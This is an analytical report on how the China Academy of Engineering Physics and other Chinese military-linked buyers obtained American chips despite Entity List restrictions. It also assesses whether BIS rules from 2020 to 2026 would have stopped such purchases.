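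The academy cannot legally avoid the licence requirement by naming someone else as the recipient. In August 2020, a BIS (2020) rule confirmed that the requirement applies when a listed organization is the purchaser or an intermediary, as well as when it is the final user. The academy itself breaks the rules if it knowingly buys goods sold in violation of them. But an American fine matters little to a Chinese weapons laboratory, or to a small dealer with no business abroad. US courts cannot reach most of the people who know that a chip is going to the academy, and companies under US jurisdiction are usually unaware of it.

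The Journal's findings therefore do not establish that Intel or Nvidia broke the law. That would require showing that a particular chip was subject to US rules and that the company knew where it was going or avoided finding out. Lin and Strumpf reported neither, and they did not accuse either company of an offence. Under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, a person is criminally liable only if they acted wilfully, and can then face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

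Selling through a distributor does not protect a company that knows where its goods are going. For example, Coastal, a Californian manufacturer, sold brushes for cleaning silicon wafers to Chinese companies on the Entity List through third-party distributors between 2021 and 2024, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The brushes were in the least restricted category of goods, and Coastal did not realize that it needed a licence. BIS still fined it $1.7 million after alleging that it knew who would receive them, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Journal produced no comparable evidence about Intel or Nvidia.

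### Who should check the buyer

BIS told the Journal that American and foreign companies were responsible for making sure their goods did not reach listed organizations. It said that identifying all the final users of mass-market products was "a large undertaking", and promised to enforce the October 2022 rules vigorously. Wolf called the restrictions "insanely difficult to enforce" in transactions overseas. The size of the market supports his view, since chip makers sold $556 billion of chips worldwide in 2021 and over a third of that went to buyers in China.

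On the day the article appeared, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in a statement that the government "doesn't have time to complain that these problems are tough" and promised a thorough review of BIS's policies and procedures (*McCaul on Reports China's Top Nuclear Weapons Lab Used Restricted American Tech*, 2023). Congress had good reason to ask how BIS enforces its list, but the article did not identify a licence that BIS had wrongly granted or a warning that it had ignored. The Register connected the story with an earlier Journal finding that the US government had approved 94 per cent of licence applications for restricted exports to China. That figure has little bearing on the academy's purchases, because there is no sign that anyone applied for a licence to make them.

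Ian Stewart, one of the experts who had reviewed the papers, proposed barring distributors from selling the technology when they do not know the end user. This might work for a V100, which has relatively few buyers, but for a GeForce card distributors would have to check every buyer, including gamers who shop on Taobao. CSET had already concluded that chips are hard to track and that a targeted crackdown on intermediaries would be difficult because the Chinese military has so many possible vendors. BIS's current guidance is less strict than Stewart's proposal. It treats uncertainty about the final owner as a red flag, particularly for advanced computing products, but it is aimed at goods that a supplier normally customizes or installs for the user, so it does not cover boxed graphics cards.

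## Later evidence and the US response, 2023 to 2026

### The academy since the Journal's article

Nobody appears to have published evidence that the academy bought American chips after 2022. The investigations published in 2026 concern other Chinese buyers. The academy may have turned to Chinese processors or rented computing power. It may also have stopped publishing its tenders, since the Journal's article gave it good reason to.

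In its December 2025 report *Containment Breach*, the House Select Committee on China identified roughly 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that had Chinese partners and acknowledged funding or other support from the US Energy Department. At least 24 of them, about half of one per cent, involved the China Academy of Engineering Physics or its affiliates. The committee also places the academy under the Central Military Commission, which fits the army's 2016 reorganization better than Hecker's account does.

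Four of the committee's six examples involve HPSTAR or the Beijing Computational Science Research Center, the best known of the affiliates that BIS listed in 2020. HPSTAR's English-language website does not mention the academy, but the computational centre publicly describes its role in defence science. In one example, researchers at Duke University worked with HPSTAR on an Energy Department grant awarded several years after BIS added HPSTAR to the Entity List. The committee calls this a failure of due diligence, which it may well have been, but it was not necessarily an export offence, because the EAR exempt most research that scientists intend to publish openly.

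Two of the examples concern computing. In a 2025 paper on high-altitude nuclear explosions, academy researchers acknowledged using software from the Flash Center, a group at the universities of Chicago and Rochester that receives money from the US nuclear weapons agency. The committee suggests that the academy took software developed for the American deterrent and used it to improve its own simulations. The acknowledgement shows only that Chinese weapons researchers used a university code that the agency had helped to pay for, not that they had access to an American computer or a weapons code.

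The other example is a 2024 paper on magnetism, which had some authors at American universities and used simulations run on a machine called Tianhe-2JK at the Beijing Computational Science Research Center. The name suggests that the machine is related to Tianhe-2, which used Intel processors, but the committee does not identify the chips in Tianhe-2JK or say when the centre acquired them.

IAPCM's own recent work is no more revealing. *pcNN-S_N* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors all work at the institute, describes a faster way to calculate how neutrons move through a material. Dividing the material into small cells gives accurate answers but takes a long time to compute, so the team used large cells and trained a neural network to correct the result in each. In a test on a simple cube, this gave a typical error of 0.23 per cent in 3.3 seconds, excluding training time. Without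 the network, cells half as wide gave an error of 0.38 per cent and took 9.5 seconds.

The network has only about 200 adjustable numbers, so any office PC could run it. Liu and colleagues do not name the processor they used, though some of the older papers that the Journal collected do. But their method illustrates how a laboratory with limited access to chips can get more out of the ones it has.

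### Other buyers

Chinese military organizations bought American chips in much the same way as the academy, but on a larger scale. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, summarizes a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The PLA is the People's Liberation Army. More than 540 of the records name a specific AI chip model. Nvidia's A100, the successor to the V100, appears in 177 of them, and the A800, a version made to comply with the first US limits, appears in 70. Together they account for nearly half of the requests, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

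These figures are not counts of illegal purchases. The A100 went on sale in 2020, so some of its 177 records probably predate the US ban of October 2022. A single purchase can also generate several records, because buyers sometimes had to advertise again after a tender failed. According to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), the records include suppliers' agreements to deliver chips but do not document final delivery.

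John Costello, who wrote the study, nevertheless told the newspaper that it showed "directly and irrefutably" that US technology was equipping the Chinese military. "Irrefutably" is too strong for this kind of evidence, but as with the academy's tenders, years of repeat orders suggest that at least some of the chips arrived.

The New York Times reports that the buyers included units working on nuclear explosive simulations, but does not name them. WireScreen's summary does not mention the academy, but it does name NUDT, the military university whose supercomputers BIS suspected of running such simulations. NUDT is therefore at least as likely as the academy to be one of the unnamed buyers. It also awarded the largest contract in the study, worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million), for a cluster of 474 nodes. The academy's November 2020 tender was much smaller, for 109 chips.

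The study identifies 374 companies behind the transactions. Some are large, publicly listed distributors. Others have a single employee and exist only to bid for contracts from one customer on the Entity List. Some suddenly switched from trading food to distributing GPUs. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, adds that American chips were often disguised in the records inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Searching only for American brand names misses those orders, so the true number is probably higher than the study's count.

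The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on the Entity List. Some buyers asked for Nvidia chips in their tenders, but the records do not show that every deal included them. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew about the transactions in its study.

Smaller purchases continued into 2026. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. One contract in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) was for four A100s for a state telecommunications research academy, which said it needed them for a communications management platform.

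In November 2026 Reuters reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University's management school had bought two H200s, which are among Nvidia's most capable AI chips, in October (*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). It paid a little-known local supplier 874,700 yuan, or roughly $130,000. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

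The university also rented chips. In January its cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan for seven months' use of servers with eight H200s each. At these prices, buying an H200 costs as much as renting one for more than four years. In April another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services that required at least 24 A100s, for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. The academy had bought chips for similar work at its own fluid dynamics laboratory.

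The closest parallel to the academy's purchases is at the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, which BIS listed in 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a June 2026 award notice for DGX Spark desktop computers and RTX 5090 graphics cards, the current top model in the GeForce range. A company in Tianjin won the contract for 148,500 yuan (about $22,000), and the notice gives the quantity only as "one batch". As in the academy's case, a listed laboratory ordered gaming cards from a domestic reseller.

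### Whether the controls slow buyers down

In response to WireScreen, Nvidia argued that the purchases were too small to matter. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the Chinese military had asked for. He said that China had enough chips of its own for every military use, "with millions to spare".

The first point is reasonable if the concern is the Chinese army training a leading AI model. It is weaker for a weapons laboratory, where a few dozen GPUs can serve several research groups. Ample domestic supplies also don't explain why military buyers kept asking for Nvidia chips by name. They may have had software written for Nvidia hardware, which is expensive to convert. But Chinese chips have become a more realistic alternative since 2020, when CSET found no military orders for high-end ones. The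 Times cites an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, of military contracts in which Huawei's AI chips were a key selling point.

Costello argues that export controls slowed the military without stopping it. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military computing centre on the Entity List, had more trouble getting chips after the US tightened its rules in 2022 and 2023. Some of its tenders failed, and it had to reissue them in a different form. Other buyers lowered their technical requirements or brought in new intermediaries. Costello estimates that the military took about a year to adapt.

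This is plausible, but it has little bearing on the academy's purchases, because the friction Costello describes comes largely from scarcity. The buyers in WireScreen's study wanted advanced AI chips, which became harder to find throughout China once Washington restricted them. Xeon processors and most GeForce cards stayed on open sale, and Fudzilla's *China Academy of Engineering Physics runs on Intel and Nvidia chips* noted that online marketplaces still stocked such chips.

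### The new rules, tested against the academy's purchases

The limits of October 2022 are product controls. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Under the original rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. At 16-bit precision, the A100 and the fastest version of the V100 score:

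A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

V100: 130 × 16 = 2,080

Even the V100s in the academy's tender therefore score less than half the limit. The Xeon and GeForce chips on sale at the time also fall below it.

Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but exchanges data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 under the controls, and added lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. Those thresholds do not cover the V100 either, because it is a large chip. A special version of the foreign direct product rule extends the limits to advanced chips made abroad, but it does not cover an ordinary GeForce card shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

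The affiliates rule of September 2025, an end-user control, extends Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed organizations own at least 50 per cent, so BIS does not have to find and name each one. The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China.

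If the rule had applied before 2020, it could have covered any trading companies the academy owned, without a separate listing for each. The resellers in the Journal's article appear to have been independent, so the rule would not have covered them. A one-person company that supplies only one laboratory is also not covered if the laboratory has no stake in it.

In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed the product controls and began to consider, case by case, licences to export the H200 and less advanced models to China. The Entity List restrictions still apply, and exporters must have safeguards to stop listed organizations from using the chips remotely, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. But more legal H200s in China could give resellers more stock to divert. Northwestern Polytechnical's records do not show whether its two H200s entered China with a licence.

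The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers rented computing power. BIS (2026) says it aims to stop customers from getting around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. "Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 each.

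An eight-chip server like those Northwestern Polytechnical rented would account for about one per cent of that total. The threshold applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so a small customer could be affected if the data centre has many other Chinese ones. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because of the risk of diversion. That could make smuggling harder, but the Journal reported nothing to suggest that the academy's chips were smuggled.

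Members of both parties in Congress have also called for chip tracking. A tracking system could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had turned up in China. It would be much less useful for a GeForce card sold legally in Chengdu, because the card would be allowed in China. To detect the academy's purchase, the system would have to identify the card's new owner or the exact building it was in, and someone would have to check the results for millions of cards.

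The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify that exported AI chips would not help the armed forces of hostile countries, and would allow Congress to block sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, but by June neither the full House nor the Senate had passed it. The bill covers AI chip exports, so it would not restrict the trade in ordinary processors either.

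| Gap | Measure | Effect on a reseller selling the academy a Xeon or GeForce chip in 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Any Chinese buyer could get advanced AI chips | Chip limits of October 2022 and 2023 | None; the chips were below the limits |
| Listed organizations could buy through unlisted companies they owned | Affiliates rule of 2025, suspended until 10 January 2027 | None, unless the academy owned at least half of the reseller |
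| Listed organizations could use licensed H200s remotely | Safeguards in the H200 licences of January 2026 | None; the licences cover other chips |
| Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad | Remote-access rule of November 2026 | None; the academy was buying chips, not renting them |
| Exporters lose sight of chips after the first sale | Chip tracking (proposed) | Little, unless it covered ordinary chips and identified their owners |
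| The government can approve AI chip exports without Congress | AI OVERWATCH Act (bill) | None; it concerns AI chips |

The academy might find it harder to repeat its purchases with the newest hardware. The standard RTX 5090 is powerful enough to need a licence for any customer in China, according to Radio Free Asia, and Nvidia makes special "D" versions for the Chinese market. The Jinan centre's award notice does not specify which version the centre ordered. The DGX Spark in the same order, however, is on general sale in China, so a reseller can buy one legally and break US rules only by passing it on to a listed customer.
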